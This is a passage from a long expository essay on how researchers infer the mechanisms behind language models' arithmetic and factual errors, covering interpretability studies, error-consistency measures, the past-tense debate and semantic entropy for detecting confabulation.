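Addition then works like turning the hands of a clock. On the circle of 10, 36 is at position 6, and moving forward by 59 leads to position 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. On the circle of 100, the same move leads to position 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

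To test whether models use the helix, they took the activity for one of the numbers and copied only the part the helix describes into a run with a different number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer, as a share of the increase from copying all the activity.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Smooth curve, no circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 37% |
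| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% |

For addition and subtraction, the circles contain most of the information the model uses. This fits Levy and Geva's conclusion, based partly on errors, that models represent digits and not just rough sizes. For multiplication by 1.5, the circles do no better than a smooth curve, and the helix fails to account for a third of the effect. Addition and multiplication may therefore rely on different information, which would partly explain why their errors differ.

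Kantamneni and Tegmark could also follow the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not find out how the model gets from two helices to the third. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

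but could not isolate that step.

Two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are also among the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use a mathematical algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues concluded that they use none. Their findings conflict less than their conclusions, because a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 can be seen as a heuristic on its own or as part of a clock formed with the neurons for the other nine digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods in use, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating patterns are part of the explanation. Some units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those for numbers that start with 9, don't fit on a circle.

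Researchers who look inside a model still have to choose a level of description, and what counts as an algorithm depends partly on that choice. So they can't determine the model's method by inspection alone.

### A mechanism that predicts its own failures

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez started from the mechanism and then turned to the errors. They trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and worked out how it adds. The model handles the digits in parallel and has only a limited way of passing carries between columns.

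This predicts trouble with *cascading carries*, where one carry sets off another. In 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000, the units make 10 and every other column makes 9, so a single carry changes every digit of the answer. The model did struggle with such sums. Long cascades are rare, since only about 4% of random five-digit sums have two neighbouring columns that both add up to 9. The fault would therefore barely lower the score on a test of random sums.

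This mechanism predicts which questions the model will get wrong and how, as VanLehn's bugs did for children. But the model learned only addition, and the researchers could understand most of what it did. When a general model gets a sum wrong, the cause may be in a part of the model that no one has described.

### Reading the right answer behind a wrong one

A model could compute the right answer and then fail to give it, but all the error analysis so far has treated a wrong answer as the result of a faulty computation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for signs that Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, computes right answers that it doesn't give.

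One study recorded a model's activity on 800 sums of three-digit numbers, half of which the model got wrong. The recordings were taken at the equals sign, just before the model answered. One set of probes was trained to read the first digit the model was about to write, and another to read the first digit of the correct answer. In the last few layers, both sets were right more than 90% of the time. Since the model got about half of the sums wrong, the second set must have read the correct digit in at least about 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

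The probes may have been doing the addition themselves, since a probe learns from examples and one that can read both numbers might learn to add them. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not yet read the correct answer well. If the probes could add, they should have been able to produce the answer at that layer. This is fair evidence but not conclusive, because the early layers may hold the digits in a form that is easy to read but hard to add.

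Sun and colleagues conclude only that the activity contains partial, noisy information about the right answer. They did not intervene on the model, so we don't know what it does with this information. Even if Gemma ignores the units when it chooses the first digit, as it would under the lookahead rule, a probe might use them.

The choice of probe also mattered. A probe that read the digit as a position along a straight line failed in every layer, while one that read it as a position on a circle did about as well as much larger probes. A researcher who had tried only the first would have concluded that the model's layers didn't encode the digit.

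The two readings can be combined into an error detector. If the predicted answer and the correct answer disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. These detectors were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on plain sums were still over 80% accurate when the model wrote out its steps for word problems. But when Sun and colleagues had the model redo the steps the probes flagged, this corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps.

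### A check that comes too early

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clearer case of a model failing to use something it can compute. They asked four small models to judge whether short solutions to word problems were valid. An error could be in the sum, the final statement or both.

| Solution | Correct? | Do the two results match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | Yes | Yes |
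| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | No | Yes |

A model that redoes the sum should reject the last three solutions, while one that only compares the two results should accept the last one, so the last solution can distinguish between these methods. Bertolazzi and colleagues had reason to expect the second outcome because they had found what they call *consistency heads*, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the two results match.

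All four models had serious difficulty with the last kind of solution. Qwen2.5 1.5B judged only 12% of these cases correctly, compared with about 60% when the error was in one place. Yet all four models gave the right answer every time when completing the sums themselves. Someone who saw only the verdicts might infer that Qwen computes 5 + 8 as 16.

The researchers then copied the activity of six consistency heads from a run in which the two results did not match. This made Qwen reject many of the solutions it had previously accepted, so the heads influence the verdict.

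The model fails because it makes the comparison before it has the correct sum. The comparison happens in middle layers such as layer 12, but probes could read the correct sum only in higher layers such as layer 22. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the activity from layer 22 to layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on matching errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and it remained about as good at detecting errors in the sum alone.

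Written reasoning may help for a similar reason. Once a model has written 13, the number is part of the text and passes through all the layers again, so an early check can use it. These experiments covered only sums of two single-digit numbers in models with up to 3.8 billion weights, and larger models may check differently.

The result means that a wrong answer can be evidence about the last step of a process but only weak evidence about the earlier ones. A close carry error, for instance, might come from a bad estimate of the carry or from a good estimate that the model reads out badly, and the digits would be the same in both cases.

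### How far can internal evidence settle the question?

Accounts of what happens inside a model are an imperfect check on inferences from errors, because the accounts are incomplete too. Anthropic's researchers call their descriptions partial because the network they trained to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku does not reproduce all of its activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced how the model adds 36 and 59, no longer focuses mainly on explaining models completely. The team now prefers work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs to investigate and catch unwanted behaviour in today's models. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

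Others are more hopeful about understanding whole models. Cammarata proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

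If they are right, labelling the parts of a model will become much easier. But Nikankin and colleagues had already labelled 91% of the important neurons and still could not explain why the model got one subtraction right and another wrong. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict which answer the model will give when thousands of neurons promote different ones.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different problems. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only problems that the model had solved, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching experiments. This makes sense for studying how a model gets sums right, but errors may come from parts that play little role in correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B got only 2% of its two-digit sums wrong, so an account could correctly describe how it handles nearly all of them without explaining any of its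 errors.

Another difference is that most of the internal evidence comes from arithmetic on numbers below 1,000 that fit in one token, while the clearest error patterns come from much longer sums. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. These include the Gemma and Qwen models used for much of the evidence on carrying.

Researchers could compare evidence from errors with evidence from inside the model more easily if they patched runs that end in a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 301 to 246 + 155 but correctly answers 401 to 250 + 151. Copying activity from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, could show where the model loses the hundred. If copying corrects the answer only in the last layers, the model may have computed the carry correctly but used it incorrectly. If copying already corrects the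 answer at the layer where the carry first appears, the model probably computed the carry incorrectly.

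## How can mechanisms that make the same errors be told apart?

Collecting more answers may not distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same wrong answers. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that very different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, including the time each answer takes.

The dispute at the time was about mental images. Someone who remembers a chess position may store something like a picture of the board, or statements such as "the knight attacks the king". Suppose a picture model answers a question in three steps. It encodes the question (*E*), transforms the result (*T*) and turns that into an answer (*D*). Let *f* translate each picture into a set of statements, and let *f*⁻¹ translate it back. A rival model that stores only statements can then use these steps, read from right to left:

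- Encode: *f E*
- Transform: *f T f*⁻¹
- Answer: *D f*⁻¹

When the rival runs all three, each *f*⁻¹ undoes the *f* before it, which leaves *D T E*. The rival therefore gives the same answers as the picture model, including the wrong ones. The proof requires only that the translation preserve every distinction and that a program could compute it in both directions.

Response times may not distinguish the two models either. In one experiment, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model could turn a grid of dots a few degrees at a time until the letter was upright. A statement model could store the letter's angle as a number and change that number in equally small steps. Both would take longer for letters further from upright.

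Anderson saw three ways to choose between mechanisms that make the same errors: simplicity, efficiency and evidence from the brain. Simplicity already helps with arithmetic. A program that adds in binary could copy every mistake of a pupil who forgets to carry tens, but unlike the pupil, it would need an extra routine to find where the decimal columns would have been.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and rejected the assumption that the states of rival theories match one to one. The proof also allows proponents of the rival theory to choose whatever processes make its predictions match. If proponents of both theories have to specify the processes before the experiment, the theories will often predict different errors. Anderson accepted that behaviour can test a representation and a process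 together, but not a representation alone.

### Does "goed" show that a child knows a rule?

Children learning English often say "went" correctly for a long time and then sometimes say "goed". They are unlikely to have copied "goed" from adults, so many researchers took it as strong evidence that children learn a rule for adding "-ed".

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that made some of the same errors without containing any rule. One set of units represented the sounds of a verb in overlapping groups of three, and another set represented the sounds of its past tense. Training changed only the strength of the connections between the two sets. The network learned many regular and irregular verbs, but it added "-ed" to some irregular ones because that ending was so common in other verbs.

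Pinker and Prince replied that they were asking whether people learn the past tense the way such networks do, and had never claimed that the networks could not learn it in principle. Their question requires evidence about people. Although the network had shown that "goed" does not prove that a child has a rule, children might still work differently from the network.

Invented verbs provided a better test, because a rule should apply to any verb, while a network that relies on similarity should have trouble with verbs that sound unlike those it has learned. *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns* reports that people readily added "-ed" to both the ordinary-sounding "plip" and the odd-sounding "ploamph". Rumelhart and McClelland's network was much more sensitive to how familiar a verb sounded. But people did rely on similarity for irregular forms, accepting "splung"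 as the past tense of "spling" but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist".

The frequency and timing of errors can also help distinguish mechanisms. *Overregularization in language acquisition* analyses 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5%, so a rule account also has to explain why children usually say "went". Its defenders propose a separate memory for irregular verbs that normally overrides the rule. Rumelhart and McClelland had suggested that the errors begin when children learn many regular verbs, but the children's speech did not support this.

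These findings count against the 1986 network more than against networks in general, because a different network might handle "ploamph" as people do. McClelland and Patterson describe broader differences between the rule and network accounts in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. The rule account predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it uniformly, and that brain damage can disrupt it separately from irregular verbs. Network accounts predict the opposite in each case. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that after 25 years it was not clear which side had won the debate.

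### Why might a model say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9?

Many children also think 4.63 is larger than 4.8. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* reports that about 30% of Australian pupils in Year 5 treat the digits after the point as a whole number, so they choose 4.63 because 63 is larger than 8. Other pupils choose 4.63 because they read it as 4 and 63 tenths. The pair 0.5 and 0.043 separates the two groups. The first group chooses 0.043 because 43 is larger than 5, while the second correctly chooses 0.5 because it reads 0.043 as 43 hundredths, which is less than 5 tenths.

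A third group knows only that a zero after the decimal point makes a number small. These pupils order decimals exactly as the second group does, so a teacher has to talk to them to tell the two groups apart.

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for the mistake in language models. The first is that models use the same whole-number reasoning as children. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Unlike Claude, which described a sum it had already done, Qwen wrote this before giving its answer, so the reasoning could have influenced the answer.

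*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the second explanation, which is that models split 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11" and so compare 11 with the 9 in 9.9. This cannot be the whole cause, because the Qwen models read numbers one digit at a time and Qwen2.5-7B still made the mistake.

A third explanation comes from the research organisation Transluce, which in 2024 linked Llama 3.1 8B's mistake of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 to units that respond to dates and Bible verses. These units could cause the mistake because September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. However, they could also be active only because 9.11 looks like a date. Researchers can test whether the units affect the answer by changing the units' activity and checking whether the answer changes.

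These explanations predict the same answer for 9.9 and 9.11 but different answers for other pairs. The table shows which number a model would choose as larger under each explanation. The correct answer is always 9.9. The last two rows are simple alternatives that a test should also rule out.

| What the model does | 9.9 or 9.11 | 9.9 or 9.12 | 9.9 or 9.85 | 9.9 or 9.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the digits after the point as a whole number | 9.11 | 9.12 | 9.85 | 9.9 |
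| Treats the numbers as dates or verses when it can | 9.11 | 9.12 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Chooses the longer number | 9.11 | 9.12 | 9.85 | 9.05 |
| Reacts to "9.11" itself | 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested five pairs of numbers on the same Llama model. In a question-and-answer format, the model wrongly said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8 and that 10.11 was larger than 10.9. It correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. None of the four explanations fits all five results. Whole-number reasoning and choosing the longer number both predict five errors, reading the numbers as dates predicts four, and a reaction to "9.11" predicts one. A problem with the digits 11 would fit all five results, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits five answers after seeing them.

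Sandoval also found that the model compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly when the prompt was formatted differently. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a correct run into a failing one fixed the answer. The same change did not fix the comparison of 10.9 and 10.11, so even these two errors may have different causes. The evidence is also weak because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of which format produced the mistake.

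A model might also compare the numbers correctly but still give the wrong answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes could read the correct comparison fairly accurately from the models' activity, but the models' answers were correct only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody seems to have shown whether this happens with 9.11.

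### How strongly do the errors favour one mechanism?

When two mechanisms predict the same kinds of error at different rates, a calculation shows how much the evidence favours one over the other. Suppose recall predicts that a share *p* of wrong products will be operand errors, and computation predicts a share *q*. If *k* out of *n* errors are operand errors, the likelihood ratio is

*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

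Suppose recall predicts that 70% of errors will be operand errors, computation predicts 30%, and 14 out of 20 observed errors are operand errors. Each operand error favours recall by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each other error favours computation by the same factor. The six other errors cancel six of the operand errors. The remaining eight favour recall by (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1.

Now suppose the rival is a way of computing that often loses count, and it predicts that 65% of errors will be operand errors. The same 20 errors then favour recall by only 1.12 to 1. Even if 70% of errors continued to be operand errors, it would take about 1,200 errors for the ratio to reach 879 to 1.

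Testing problems on which the mechanisms tend to give different answers helps much more than collecting extra errors. If recall gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 90% of the time and the other mechanism gives it 10% of the time, seeing such an answer on each of three different problems favours recall by 9³, or 729 to 1.

A large ratio can favour a mechanism that is wrong. If all 20 errors were operand errors, the ratio would favour recall over the rival that predicts 30% by about 23 million to 1. But recall would produce that result only about once in 1,250 tests, so both predictions would probably be wrong.

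The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If the 20 errors came from ten problems that the model answered twice in the same way, only ten errors would be independent, seven of them operand errors, and the ratio would fall from 879 to about 30. In an extreme case, Sandoval ran single prompts 1,000 times with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token, so the repeats add almost no evidence beyond the first answer.

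Random drawing does not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. In three of four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of about 0.9. For different models, it was about 0.6. With a correlation of *r*, an average of *M* answers is only as precise as

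*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Ten answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1, and one answer from each of ten models is worth about 1.6. The exact figures would differ for multiplication errors, but asking many different problems is clearly better than asking a few problems many times.

### Do two systems fail on the same questions?

Some researchers compare two systems directly instead of comparing each one with a proposed mechanism. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues calculate as

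κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions that both systems get right or both get wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If two systems are each 95% accurate, *c*ₑ is 90.5%. If their results match on 95% of questions, κ is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

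Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. They are necessary only when the errors are systematic. Two pupils who use the same correct method of subtraction but make random slips would have a κ near 0.

The measure also ignores which wrong answer each system gives. A pupil with the Smaller-From-Larger bug and a pupil with the Borrow-No-Decrement bug fail on the same subtraction problems, so κ is 1 even though their wrong answers usually differ.

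*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, CAPA, to correct this. It uses the same formula, but counts systems as agreeing only when they choose the same option, and *c*ₑ accounts for wrong answers that match by luck. It can also use the probability a model gives to each option, so two models count as similar if one splits 51% to 49% between two options and the other splits 49% to 51%.

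For example, suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. Both are right on 50% of the questions, and both are wrong on 30%. Error consistency is 0.58 whichever wrong options they choose. If each model puts all its probability on its answer, CAPA is 0.66 when the models always choose the same wrong option as each other on the questions both get wrong, and 0.15 when they never do.

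Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more agreement among accurate models, and among those with the same developer or design. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time. The rate would have been 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

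Unrelated systems can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this agreement to wrong options that look right.

A fair baseline for chance agreement therefore has to reflect how attractive each wrong option is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates this for each question from the answers of models outside the pair being compared. If other models' wrong answers split 80%, 10% and 10% among three options, two unrelated models would match 66% of the time when both are wrong. A match rate of 70% would then be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, although it is more than twice the usual baseline.

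### Does damage reveal different mechanisms?

If two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, damage should sometimes remove one and spare the other, so defenders of the rule account expect brain damage to affect regular and irregular verbs differently. But some abilities may fail first only because they are harder to preserve.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, tested this on eight models. They added random noise to the models' weights, set some weights to zero, switched off neurons or removed whole layers. They also compressed the models with three common methods, two that remove weights and one, GPTQ, that stores them less precisely. They then measured performance on 16 tasks, including addition, naming capital cities and answering science questions.

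They describe the share of an ability that survives as

exp(−*n* × *h*)

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task. If damage leaves half of an ability with a fragility of 1, it leaves a quarter of one with a fragility of 2. Changing the kind of damage mostly changed *h*. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed had a median correlation of 0.90 between different kinds of random damage.

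Three features of the tasks predicted much of this order. Abilities failed earlier when the undamaged model favoured the right answer by a smaller margin, when the answer was rare in a large collection of text, and when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Sums with more numbers also failed earlier.

Damage shifted wrong answers towards familiar ones. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one more common in text than the right one. This resembles *semantic dementia*, a disease in which people lose unfamiliar knowledge first, but Wang and Bagci say the likeness does not show "shared mechanisms". Many kinds of damage can cause a drift towards common answers, so the drift is weak evidence about how a model normally works.

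Some errors came from the answer format rather than from lost knowledge. When moderately damaged models had to write each answer twice, 83% of their errors broke the required format, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Counting all of these errors as wrong answers would greatly overstate how much the models had forgotten.

The order is not always shared. Under GPTQ, the order in one model barely predicted the order in another, and long tasks such as writing code often changed position. In these cases the order depends more on the kind of damage or the model, so the pattern of errors might reveal more about the mechanism.

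### A procedure for separating rival mechanisms

These problems have partial remedies, which work best in a fixed order.

1. **Fix the error classes and chance baselines before looking at the answers.** Some wrong answers fit two classes, so the researcher must decide in advance where they belong. The baseline also has to fit the task, since even the chance of a wrong digit being odd or even like the right one differs between columns of a product.

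2. **Write down the errors that each mechanism predicts.** This includes the processes as well as what the model stores, because of Anderson's objection. "The model treats 9.11 as a date" predicts little until someone says what it does with 9.85, which is not a date. The list should also include dull rivals, such as choosing the longer number.

3. **Choose questions on which the predictions differ.** One team playing BUGGY went wrong because it tried only problems that suited its first idea. Finding good questions can take several rounds. Steinle and Stacey (2003) point out that researchers need to know how pupils think in order to write the questions, but need the questions to find out how pupils think. Their own work began with a test of 25 pairs of decimals and the answers of 1,853 students, which they used to refine the categories and then the test.

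4. **Allow for mixtures.** In a 1987 paper on children's addition, Siegler warned that an average over several strategies can look like a single strategy that few children use. The University of Melbourne also reports that children often hold contradictory ideas about decimals and switch between them. Suppose a model recalls half of its products and computes the rest, and that 70% of its recall errors and 30% of its computation errors are operand errors. If both methods fail equally often, the total is 50%, which fits neither. If recall fails on 5% of problems and computation on 20%, the total is 38%, because four fifths of the errors come from computation. The model would then seem to compute far more often than it does. Separating familiar problems from unfamiliar ones, or short written solutions from long ones, may reveal the mixture.

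5. **Predict the answers to new questions.** The idea that Llama has trouble with the digits 11 came from the five pairs it explains, so those pairs cannot test it. It predicts that the model will wrongly choose 6.11 over 6.9 but will get 6.12 and 6.9 right. If it gets both right or both wrong, the idea fails. Each new prediction should concern a different problem, not another attempt at the same one.

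6. **Change something that only one mechanism depends on.** Singh and Strouse did this when they used commas to change how GPT-3.5 grouped digits. For 9.11, a researcher could say that the numbers are lengths in metres. This should reduce the errors if the model is treating them as dates, but not if it is comparing 11 with 9. Inside the model, switching off the date units should fix 9.12 as well as 9.11, without making other comparisons worse. Random damage is much less useful here because it affects many mechanisms at once.

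## Do made-up answers have a recognisable pattern?

Researchers can compare a wrong sum with the right one digit by digit. They can learn less from a wrong birthplace, because no calculation connects it to the right one. They can still check whether the answer changes when the model is asked again, whether it would be right for a related question, and whether the model also gives it to other questions.

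### Confabulation in patients and in models

Doctors used the word confabulation for people before AI researchers borrowed it. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is poor because of damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he also says that he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he could have four children by then, he falsely answers that he adopted them. Without meaning to deceive anyone, Henry fills the gap with something plausible given what he remembers, and then defends it. Claude did something similar when it described carrying a 1 that it had never carried.

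Doctors disagree about where such answers come from. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* sets out two theories. One is that patients recall real events but put them at the wrong time, so a false answer has a definite source in the patient's life. The other is that they search a damaged memory and retrieve the wrong thing.

The general definition of confabulation in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* covers statements and actions that unintentionally conflict with a person's history or situation, even if the answer stays the same from one day to the next. On Bernecker's (2017) account in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, a person confabulates when an apparent memory lacks the right causal link to the past, so a confabulated answer can be true by accident.

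OATML calls a language model's answer a confabulation only if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes between attempts. When OATML's researchers asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Only the second counts as a confabulation. Bernecker might count both, because a model that picks the last letter at random is right only by luck.

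### Measuring whether the answers agree

OATML's method, published in *Nature* in 2024, turns "arbitrary" into a number called *semantic entropy*. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random drawing of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group if the question was about the capital of France.
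3. Calculate −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the probability. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a little-known bridge opened. It answers 1931 four times, 1928 three times, 1934 twice and 1940 once. The four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 1.28 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different years would give 2.30. If the model answers 1931 all ten times, the entropy is 0, even if 1931 is wrong.

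OATML tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning and 50% for guessing. The test counted every wrong answer, including repeated errors that the method cannot catch, so the method should do better on confabulations alone.

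Semantic entropy also beat a detector that OATML had trained to recognise errors of any kind. OATML takes this as evidence that confabulations are one of the main types of error. The argument is indirect, and the trained detector scored only 69%, so semantic entropy may have won because that detector was weak.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

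OATML's open models date from 2023, and researchers have since changed the method in several ways. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists versions that measure how similar two answers are instead of sorting them into groups. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores single claims in a long answer by drawing 25 more answers and recording whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 60% on the measure described above, while the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 82%. The questions differed from OATML's, so the 60% shows how much the result depends on the test, not that the method has become worse.

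### Wrong answers that repeat

A false belief that a model picked up in training makes its answers as consistent as knowledge does. An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lets us estimate how common such errors are. Each of four leading models from 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, it submitted the first, and otherwise it declined to answer.

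The paper reports the share of right answers and the score after subtracting the wrong ones, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong without the check | Wrong with the check | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 67% |

In three of the models, about a third of the errors remained after the check, presumably because the model had given the same wrong answer twice. Even without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions. If its answers varied most on those questions, its remaining errors would mostly be wrong answers it gives repeatedly. The figures are rough because two guesses can match by chance and each model judged its own answers.

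Consistency checks, which look for answers that change between attempts, may miss a larger share of errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary between attempts become much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stay about as common or increase. Suppose a small model makes 80 varying and 20 repeated errors in a thousand answers, and a larger one makes 20 of each. The larger model makes less than half as many errors, but a consistency check misses half of them instead of a fifth.

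The paper proposes consulting a second model, since different models often repeat different errors. This improved detection in three model families. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so consulting a second model may become less useful as models improve.

### Borrowed, default and scattered answers

Psychologists learned most about multiplication errors by asking where the wrong number came from. Asking the same about a model's made-up answers to factual questions suggests three patterns. The answers may be *borrowed* from something related, as when someone says 4 × 7 is 21, which is the answer to 3 × 7. They may be *defaults*, such as the most common answer of the right type. Or they may be *scattered*, as we would expect from guesses.

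| Pattern | Example | Same question again | Same question about other people or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | Barack Obama was born in Chicago | Same answer | Different answers |
| Default | Every question in Greek about a place gets Athens | Same answer | Same answer |
| Scattered | A new birthday each time | Different answers | Different answers |

Semantic entropy separates scattered answers from the other two patterns. A researcher has to ask about other people or places to tell a borrowed answer from a default. If a model answers "Athens" ten times to one question, the researcher can't tell whether it has substituted Athens for another Greek city or gives "Athens" whenever it lacks the answer.

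A default can also be a mixture of answers. The model that Kang and colleagues trained to split unfamiliar questions evenly between B and C would have an entropy of about 0.69 on each, so it would look as if it were guessing. The default becomes visible only when the same split appears across many questions.

Repeating a question that has many possible answers can help distinguish random guesses from borrowed or default answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. A model that guessed evenly among 365 dates would give the same date on a second attempt only 0.3% of the time, so one repeated wrong date would be good evidence of a borrowed or default answer. The 1 January answer may be a default, because databases often use that date when they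 have no exact one.

### How common is each pattern?

Few researchers have counted factual errors by their likely source, and none of the counts seems to separate all three patterns. *X-FACTR* (2020), a study of much older models, sorted more than 400 errors in English, Spanish and Greek. About a quarter repeated all or part of the question's subject. Others were clear defaults. Athens was a common wrong answer when a Greek prompt asked for a place, and "flute" was the Spanish model's answer for most musicians' instruments. Another 7% of the English errors were related to the right answer, as a borrowed answer would be.

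*BEAR* (2024), a later study, found no clear classes among the errors of Llama 2 13B. The model rated "Turkey" as the most likely place of death for Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist who died in Sweden. That answer could come from his place of birth, or from a usually correct heuristic that people die in their home country. The model also placed Elidir Fawr, a Welsh mountain, in the Massif Central in France. This looks random, but it would be a default if the model gave the same answer for other mountains.

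*FactNet* (2026) gives more precise figures. Among wrong answers, 34% confused related people or things with similar names, 28% substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave a wrong number with the right unit. The first two groups could be counted as borrowed answers, which would make up 62% of errors. However, a quarter of the questions were about dates, a quarter about quantities, and the rest about relationships and places. The shares of errors are close to this mix, so they may mainly reflect what the researchers asked. *FactNet* also had no category for defaults.

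Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by their cause inside the model instead of by their content. They asked 12,293 questions and blocked attention heads from passing on information about the subject of each question. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated* with the subject. Their example is "Obama was born in Chicago", an associated error because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. Other errors were *unassociated*, such as a city made up for someone the model had no information about.

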